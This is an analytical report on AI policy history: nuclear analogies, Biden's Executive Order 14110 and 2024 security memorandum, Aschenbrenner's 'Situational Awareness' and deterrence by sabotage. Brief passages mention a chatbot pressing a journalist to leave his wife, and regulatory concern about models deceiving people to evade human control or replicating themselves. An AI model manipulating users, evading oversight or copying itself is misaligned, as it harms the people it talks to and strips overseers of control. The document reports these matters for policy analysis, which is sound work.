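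The other condition is that people believe the technology makes a serious problem rarer, even though it makes the problem far worse when it does occur. Many people credit nuclear deterrence with preventing major wars. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A president who serves for four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem acceptable in exchange for peace. Over a century the risk is about 63%, so deterrence would probably fail even if each government's decision to rely on it seemed reasonable at the time.

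Rendall, in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because people alive today get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. Surveys suggest the public does not consciously reason this way. Many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. Such a war seems far off to them, and they do not think they can do anything about it.

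The lock-in article suggests that the same conditions might apply to AI. The first clearly does, since experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Whether the second does depends on the kind of danger AI poses. Some researchers expect a single dangerous transition, after which humanity either has safe superintelligent systems or does not. In that case, there would be no long series of small gambles. But if developers have to keep every new generation of systems under control, each release could offer large profits at a risk that looks small, and the nuclear pattern would repeat.

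### Problems with the explanation

Part of Sears's conclusion is true by definition. If failure means that states did not do enough about a danger, then every failure leaves the danger in place. The claim that national framing *causes* failure is not true by definition, but testing it requires judging which narrative was dominant without looking at the outcome. Even then, rivalry could explain both the narrative and the failure. Stalin did not need a narrative to distrust an American plan, and his distrust alone might have been enough to defeat it.

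The successes Sears cites also raise the question of how far cooperation depended on national interest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the weapons. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, suggests in the tribute *Nathan Sears* an example of cooperation that Sears left out, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles, which helped each trust that its own deterrent would work.

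Biological weapons are the best example of national interest and humanity's interest favouring the same policy. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for a treaty and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. Nixon also appealed to the interest of humanity, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". National interest alone would probably have been enough to justify the decision, which helped lead to a common ban in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

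Belfield doubts that Sears should have counted the ban as a success, because the convention had no inspection system and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. The American decision shows that a government may give up a weapon for selfish reasons if it expects to lose little. The bomb looked far more useful to Truman and Stalin than anthrax did to Nixon, and many officials now see advanced AI as useful in the way the bomb was.

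Lewis-Jones accepts that states will protect humanity only if they come to see this as part of their own national security. This is a more hopeful view of national interest than Sears's, but it gives governments an easy excuse, since they can describe almost any policy as good for both humanity and national security.

Hobson and Corry's warning about "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" also applies to the Baruch Plan. Baruch spoke for everyone who might die in a nuclear war, and he may well have been sincere, but his plan also suited the one country that had the bomb. The Soviet Union objected to it on much the same grounds. Sears himself said, in a 2020 conversation that Belfield recounts, that his work was guilty of "papering-over difference" in its effort to create a single humanity.

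Their objection shows that a rival will look at what each side keeps during the transition, even when a plan is written in universal terms. The plan may still have been a good idea, because an international authority could have served American interests and also made nuclear war less likely.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Researchers compare AI with nuclear technology because both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. AI raises a problem like the one the Acheson–Lilienthal panel faced. A model that helps a company defend its network may also help someone attack one, and an inspector cannot tell from the model what its owner intends.

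The comparison is weaker on who owns the technology. In 1945 the American government already had the bombs, the laboratories and the uranium, and Congress had only to choose which part of government would hold them. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so an agency that wants control must first get access by contract, law or pressure. Ord, another of the researchers whom Hatz reviews, argues from the history of Soviet spying that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, which would leave little time for safety work at the end. His argument applies to current proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI.

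Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which are physical and radioactive, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. Some researchers would therefore control the advanced chips that AI developers need. Sastry and colleagues favour this but admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium. They also admit that nuclear history has no close equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights, which anyone could then copy. Baker is more optimistic and thinks that, with enough preparation, the problem could become no bigger than those inspectors have managed with nuclear weapons.

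In 1946, people agreed about what one atomic bomb could do but not about whether such bombs could end civilisation. AI lacks the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima, according to several studies, and it has produced nothing like the sight of a ruined city. But agreement about AI is limited in a similar way, because people more readily accept that a model can break into a computer network than that its successors could kill everyone. A government that acts on the danger it has seen may put off dealing with the larger one, as governments did after 1946.

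Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the technologies differ, because there are still lessons in a policy that would fail for AI, and because the radical plans of 1946 make bold proposals easier to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that there was only one such episode and that the historical record may be biased. Boudreaux and colleagues are pessimistic about a treaty for now, because they think broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and see what they would gain from mutual restraint.

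## From the 2023 extinction statement to the 2024 National Security Memorandum

Many of the people who warn about AI see the atomic scientists as their predecessors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which accompanied the one-sentence statement about extinction on 30 May, quoted Oppenheimer. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and said that reducing the risk would "require global action". President Biden later issued an executive order that covered much more than security. Then, seventeen months after the statement, he signed a national security memorandum that told the NSA to prepare secret tests of AI models and made keeping an American lead a goal of the whole government.

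### A warning without a policy

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not say who should act or how, which suited its purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that a preamble said people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming extreme.

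The statement's influence on later policy is hard to trace because the signatories asked only that the risk be made a priority, so almost any measure on AI safety could count as a response. If they had asked for a licensing agency, one could check whether Biden created it.

### How the issue reached the White House

Biden's staff were probably working on AI before the statement came out. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, begins in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, was causing fears about plagiarism and lost jobs, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently tried to persuade a New York Times writer to leave his wife. Reed, whose job was to develop the administration's AI strategy, began to think people might not be worried enough. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google,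 and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House.

Reed later told reporters that Biden had been alarmed to see fake images of himself and his dog, and to hear technology that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample (News 12). Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards (Fortune, 2023). The film is about loss of control, but Reed's account is an anecdote told to the press and is weak evidence. Barack Obama also had some influence. He discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June and spoke to company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach, according to Good Morning America.

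### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the order directed more than fifty federal agencies to take more than a hundred actions.

Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI, so Biden had to work with existing laws. For the strictest part of the order, he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Under this law, the Commerce Department was to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious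 risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model had performed in tests by people trying to make it misbehave. Until the government wrote standards for such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and whether the model could replicate itself.

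Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, but a company knows how much computing power it plans to use. The order therefore set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days, though in practice it would take longer because computers rarely run at their theoretical maximum. Commerce was to set permanent thresholds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

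The reporting rule was based on a defence law, but in substance it was ordinary regulation and did not let Commerce stop a training run or forbid a release. Biden drew more heavily on emergency powers when dealing with foreigners. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks, citing a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. Biden most likely used these powers in both cases because they were available and there was no AI law to use instead. An issue can therefore be treated legally as a security matter because Congress has not passed other legislation to deal with it.

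Much of the rest of the order dealt with ordinary domestic policy. The Labor Department was to report on how to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and to write principles for employers after consulting unions. It was also to remind employers who monitor staff with AI that they must still pay for all hours worked. The Attorney General was to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. Other agencies were to issue guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening, and to make sure that people refused public benefits by an automated system could appeal to a human. Many of these provisions put into practice the administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out before ChatGPT and the extinction statement.

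The civil rights and labour sections relied mainly on reports, guidance and existing laws, but Biden used national defence as the basis for the duty that fell directly on AI developers.

### What the memorandum assigned to whom

The order also required the national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to prepare a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work. Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October.

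The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing. The institute was a new civilian body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, and to write guidance for companies on measuring and reducing risks. Its tests were unclassified, and other agencies were to run classified tests alongside them. Both kinds of test were voluntary for the companies.

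| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | A plan by the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute, then a pilot project at the Energy Department |
| Models that act autonomously | AI Safety Institute | None in the published text |
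| Discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to rights | AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | None in the published text |

The memorandum assigned each agency the dangers it already knew. The Energy Department builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and its testers would need "restricted data", the category of secret that Congress created in 1946. A civilian standards institute could hardly have done that job. The arrangement fits the idea that agencies own issues, but a sensible official with no interest in bureaucratic politics would also have chosen it.

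The row on autonomy is the most relevant to extinction. The institute was to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or automate the development of other models that could. No security agency had to study this. The NSA's task was to assess how much AI systems could speed up cyberattacks "if misused", which implies misuse by a person. A model that broke into a network without anyone asking it to would not have fit fully within either task.

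The institute was tied to the security agencies. They had to share their test results with it within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed, and it had to report to the president at least once a year through the national security adviser. It had no role in evaluating AI that the government wanted to use for national security. Officials testing AI for biological weapons risks also had to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

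### Keeping the lead

Biden's first objective in the memorandum was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. He saw little conflict between safety and staying ahead of competitors. He warned that if the government was too slow to use AI for national security, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", which would damage human rights and safety worldwide as well as American security.

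Many of the memorandum's practical measures were meant to help the United States outcompete other countries in AI. Attracting skilled foreigners became a national security priority, and officials were to speed up permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them. Intelligence agencies were to look for ways foreign governments could disrupt the supply of chips or steal model weights. The published text does not name China, but China was almost certainly the competitor its drafters had most in mind.

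Biden also told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international AI rules through the UN, the G7 and other bodies, with guidance on engaging with competitors. Plans to develop and use AI jointly covered only "select allies and partners". The memorandum left room for the cooperation that the extinction statement's supporters wanted, but its instructions for staying ahead were far more detailed.

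The limits on use applied to the government's own AI. Military uses had to stay within a responsible human chain of command. A separate framework would list prohibited uses and set minimum safeguards, such as testing and human oversight, for "high impact" uses. Agencies had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers. Each agency would design its own process for waiving the safeguards when they interfered with a critical mission. The framework was to be public as far as possible. The memorandum also had a classified annex, which covered matters including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so nobody outside government can judge the balance of the whole policy.

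### What the wording can show

To measure how American institutions talk about AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and The New York Times. For the government texts, they searched department websites for documents that explicitly dealt with AI and national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they kept some that did not fit their expectations.

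They then coded the passages, which means labelling them by theme. They took their first codes from securitization theory and added others after a round of reading, for a total of thirty. They used the software Atlas.ti to count how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together. The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization", which appeared with "adversary" 18 times. The texts seldom discussed catastrophe and military rivalry in the same passage.

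Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare Biden's order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the commission used the language of threat and the White House mostly used the language of risk, and that their different mandates may explain this. The share for "militarization" was even higher, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which serves Congress. A 2024 State Department speech contained no security language, whether of threat or of risk.

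The gap between the commission and the order is large, and it would probably remain even if some passages were coded differently. Its cause is much less clear. The two documents had different mandates, but the study's reference list dates the commission's report to November 2019, four years before the order, so ChatGPT's release and a change of president also came between them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise the change of president as a possible explanation because most of the threat-based government texts date from Trump's first term, but they found too few documents to settle the matter.

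The two documents also had different purposes. An executive order directs agencies, so it is bound to contain a lot of regulation, and a commission on national security is bound to discuss the military. Biden had also left military and intelligence uses to the memorandum, which the study does not discuss. Coding the order and the memorandum as one policy would probably put militarization above 1.60%. The percentages also don't measure how much each passage mattered, since a binding duty on companies and a passing remark about rules can each count once.

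Twenty-five texts chosen for their relevance cannot represent everything that officials, scientists and journalists wrote, and the researchers do not report whether a second coder would have reached similar results. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study. That does not make the counts wrong, but it is relevant to their conclusion that managing risks works better than identifying threats. Most importantly, wording shows only how a government justified a policy in public. Finding out why it adopted the policy would require drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who wrote it.

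### Whether the extinction warnings caused the policy

The word "extinction" does not appear in the order's statement of purpose, principles or safety provisions, or anywhere in the published memorandum, but parts of both documents reflect the concern behind it. The order refers to evading human control and to self-replication, both steps by which a model might escape its developers, and the memorandum includes tests for autonomy. These passages are hard to explain as a response to deepfakes, plagiarism or China, and they suggest that somebody involved in the drafting took loss of control seriously.

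The best-supported candidate is the think tank RAND. A hostile letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the section on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson said that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter adds that the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. That match is weak evidence, because other people may have made the same recommendations, but written drafts would have given RAND a direct way to shape the text.

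Senator Ted Cruz went further in 2024, arguing that AI fellows working in federal agencies were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has also funded work on AI's long-term risks. Cruz complained that large AI companies would benefit, which is different from saying that fear of extinction dominated White House policy. Even the Washington Examiner's critical article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that officials' ties to a think tank do not mean that it or its donors dictated their opinions.

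The civilian institute also hired people who shared the concern. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) notes that Paul Christiano, who had just become the institute's head of AI safety, thought there was a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The paper is also an example of how advocates adapted the warning for officials. It presents loss of control as a national security emergency, alongside the theft of model weights and the spread of biological weapons, and proposes a government hotline, regular emergency drills and resident inspectors inside AI companies, like those at nuclear plants. Presenting the danger as a security issue was not enough to get any of these three proposals into the memorandum that Biden published a few months later.

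ChatGPT probably did more than the statement to start the process. It made AI hard for a president to ignore and gave the researchers who signed the statement an audience they had lacked. If it prompted both the statement and the order, the five months between them are poor evidence that the statement led to the order. Biden would very likely have issued an order on AI without the statement. That order might have included less about AI evading human control, though drafters who already worried about this did not need the statement to prompt them.

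Competition with China better explains other parts of the policy, especially the memorandum's measures on foreign spying, skilled immigration and data centres. These concerns predated ChatGPT. The commission was preoccupied with China in its report, and in 2019 Trump signed an order with a section on protecting the American advantage in AI. But competition does not explain why Biden asked a civilian institute to look for dangerous behaviour in American models, or why he ordered a report on AI in parole decisions.

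Demonstrated cyber capability, the other main rival explanation, explains less in this period than it does in 2026. Officials were dividing up the work based on forecasts. Biden told the NSA to develop tests for offensive cyber threats, and his earlier order had told the Energy Department to prepare for "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities. When models later became much better at breaking into networks, the NSA already had a written mandate to test them.

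### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation was item "ggg" on a list in another executive order, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Counsel Stack's online copy of the relevant federal law. Later that month, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

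Revoking the order ended its sections on workers and civil rights and its instruction to make developers report large training runs. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could demand such reports again. Revocation did not cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document, but Trump's review covered it because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of the order. The memorandum's testing deadlines all fell after Biden left office. The NSA had until 21 February 2025 to develop its cyber tests, and the institute had until 22 April to test its first two models, so Trump's officials would decide how seriously to take the deadlines.

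The AI Safety Institute also survived, though it was renamed in June 2025. The parts of Biden's policy that lasted were thus mostly those housed in agencies that tested models or defended the country. Issue ownership would predict this, but a president who disliked Biden's civil rights policies and wanted to beat China would have kept much the same parts. Trump issued his own national security memorandum, NSPM-11, in 2026.

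## "Situational Awareness" and the call for a government superintelligence project

In June 2024, while Biden's staff were still working on the memorandum, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The memorandum would leave AI development to the companies and ask to test their models, but Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the smartest humans) and thought that it should.

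### From fast progress to a state project

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter, begins the argument with the speed of AI progress. Aschenbrenner compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He estimates that the computing power used in training roughly triples each year and that better algorithms provide a similar gain, for a combined improvement of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He also counts gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. He therefore calls it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will exist by 2027. AGI systems could then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

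Within two months, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have moved much earlier since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade, so Aschenbrenner's date is less of an outlier than it was, though it may still be wrong.

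In *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues for the next premise, that whoever has superintelligence will militarily dominate everyone who lacks it. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a hundred-hour ground war. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. He argues that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were fired, using swarms of mouse-sized drones and sensors that find submarines.

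Aschenbrenner also thinks the United States is about to give this advantage away. A finished model is only a large file on a computer, and in *Lock down the labs* he complains that AI companies compare their security with that of ordinary tech startups. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Later work supports the general worry. An April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. RAND considers the techniques behind AI progress far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

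Aschenbrenner admits that Chinese models in 2024 at best matched those of second-tier American companies. He expected China to catch up by stealing algorithms and by building faster. China's factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in a decade the country had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

From these premises, Aschenbrenner predicts in the chapter *The Project* that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He argues that a private company cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without necessarily being nationalised. A few hundred researchers might move to a secure site while Congress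 spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. He describes this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option.

In terms of securitization theory, "Situational Awareness" is one of the purest threat-based arguments in the AI debate. It names an adversary and a deadline, and it justifies secrecy, constant monitoring of researchers and the merger of competing firms. Its referent object, the thing to be protected, is "the free world".

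### How the danger becomes a reason to hurry

Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control of superintelligence seriously. In *Parting Thoughts* he sets out what he calls "AGI realism", which has three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He uses the third tenet, which sounds like a reason for caution, to support the second.

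Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in "Situational Awareness" that making superintelligence safe might require a pause of perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead over China could pause that long, but one with a two-month lead would not dare to. He concludes that anyone who cares about safety should want the United States to get as far ahead as possible beforehand, and that this lead matters more if the technology is more dangerous.

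A treaty could in principle provide the same time, but Aschenbrenner calls this hope "fanciful". A government that believes AI is powerful enough to be dangerous will also believe that it is powerful enough to decide a war, so it has reason both to negotiate a treaty and to cheat on it. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country with a secret crash programme could defeat one that kept its word. He would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on China's own AI.

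A Chinese government could object to this deal much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as proof that his approach works, but that was a bargain between superpowers that were vulnerable to each other, so it is a poor precedent for terms that a winner dictates.

The plan also requires a president, once the country has a lead, to use it to make time for safety work. That would mean slowing down a project created to win a race, perhaps while intelligence agencies warned that China was catching up. Aschenbrenner describes this dilemma and says he is not confident that a government would handle it well, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

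*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in an American military journal, also links winning the AGI race with averting existential risk. It calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the free world do both at once.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, five months after the essay came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a similar project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China meant for national security. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority. Private companies would still have done most of the work, as Aschenbrenner expected.

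The commission can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme. It is unclear whether the essay influenced the recommendation. Gladstone AI's report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), cites the commission, the essay and a social media post by Ivanka Trump close together, which suggests that the same circle of readers knew all three. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project predates the essay. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch.

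Gladstone AI also warned that a project using existing suppliers might install Chinese sabotage tools in its own data centres, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan and many other parts come from China. Replacing those suppliers would take years, and a race that might end in 2027 may not leave enough time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, rejected the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. Schmidt and Wang both took competition with China seriously. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in January 2025 Wang had taken out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

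Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that a rival that saw the United States approaching superintelligence would have good reason to attack first. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres, since a vast facility in the desert would be hard to hide and easy to hit. They think the great powers can already threaten each other in this way, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

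*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes stabilising the standoff by having governments make clear which steps would provoke which response, and by building data centres far from cities. It also recommends keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and manufacturing more chips in the United States. Aschenbrenner had also foreseen attacks on data centres, but he took them as a reason to defend the buildings.

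Deterrence by sabotage does not require governments to trust each other, but they do have to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A government might miss an algorithmic breakthrough, or bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival had made one. Intelligence agencies would also have a larger role than they do in testing models, since they would do most of the monitoring and sabotage.

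### What the government adopted

The Trump administration embraced the idea of an AI race but not the government project that "Situational Awareness" called for. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", aims for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan's main methods are removing regulation, speeding up construction and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The plan does not merge the AI companies or move their researchers to a secure site.

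One reason is that senior officials did not share Aschenbrenner's first premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. That goal gives officials little reason to restrict access to the technology.

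The administration did accept the trade-off between speed and safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project in name. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, semiconductors and critical materials. AI companies take part as partners and continue to develop their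 own models.

The order does not make AGI a goal or give the Energy Department control over the companies, so the Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science, not the project that Aschenbrenner or the commission had in mind. It might still make such a project easier to start. The Energy Department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and handles their secrets, and it now has a mandate to build a large AI platform with its own security rules. If issue ownership works as the earlier cases suggest, the department would be the obvious place for a later president to put a superintelligence project.

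In the personal blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judges the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That seems fair so far, although the 2027 or 2028 deadline has not passed. Aschenbrenner also expected officials to act only after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself. If he is right, demonstrated capability will cause any government project, and essays like his will mostly have given officials a plan for responding.

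### Whether the essay helps to create the race

Gideon Futerman, a critic of the essay, sees it as a performance in the sense of securitization theory, not only a description of what will happen. Aschenbrenner tells officials that national survival depends on reaching AGI first, and Futerman argues that officials who believe this will start racing even if nobody is racing against them. He draws on Sears's theory that great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity when each treats the others as the danger. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

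His historical examples are better evidence than the word count. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's effort had failed, and in the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Security agencies can therefore believe they are behind when they are ahead. If that happened again, the United States could have the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants and never feel safe enough to use it. Futerman also fears that secrecy would push safety researchers aside, as it did many atomic scientists, and weaken the standards, tests and company commitments that have developed through ordinary politics.

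Some readers disagreed. One expected AI to become useful to armed forces before it could threaten everyone, so governments would probably step in regardless of what anyone wrote. Another said that Futerman had not shown why an appeal to humanity would work for AI. Most of the attempts that Sears studied did fail. The second reader thought there was so much opposition to sensible measures that approaching security officials looked like the best remaining option, even if it led more or less inevitably to a Manhattan Project, and asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was likely to succeed.

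Futerman answered that pessimism about cooperation does not make racing the next best choice, because racing would also damage the ordinary safety measures that remain. This is a good but partial answer. The argument that states will act anyway is a strong reply to the idea that one essay could start a race, since Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, twenty months before the essay appeared. It is a weaker defence of Aschenbrenner's plan. Even if state involvement is inevitable, a government can guard model weights and test for dangerous capabilities without aiming for dominance.

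### Doubts about a decisive lead

A student of international relations, writing in early 2025, criticized AGI realism on different grounds. The student argued that most wars are limited, and that the side with better technology often loses them because it is not willing to commit enough to win. The United States had overwhelming superiority in Afghanistan and still left in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. A bid for dominance may also drive other countries to unite against the leader. The student would treat only some parts of AI as security matters, such as the unrestricted release of dangerous models and the use of AI in weapons.

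Afghanistan is not a very close comparison, because Aschenbrenner is writing about disarming a great power, not governing an occupied country. The Gulf War comparison is also flawed, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991 and his argument depends on being able to destroy China's. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI system could attack. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

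Nobody can settle the military question before superintelligence exists, but there is some evidence on how long technological leads last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson infer that racing ahead can speed up the country behind. They acknowledge that American stealth aircraft and the Western machines that print the most advanced chips have kept their lead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs.

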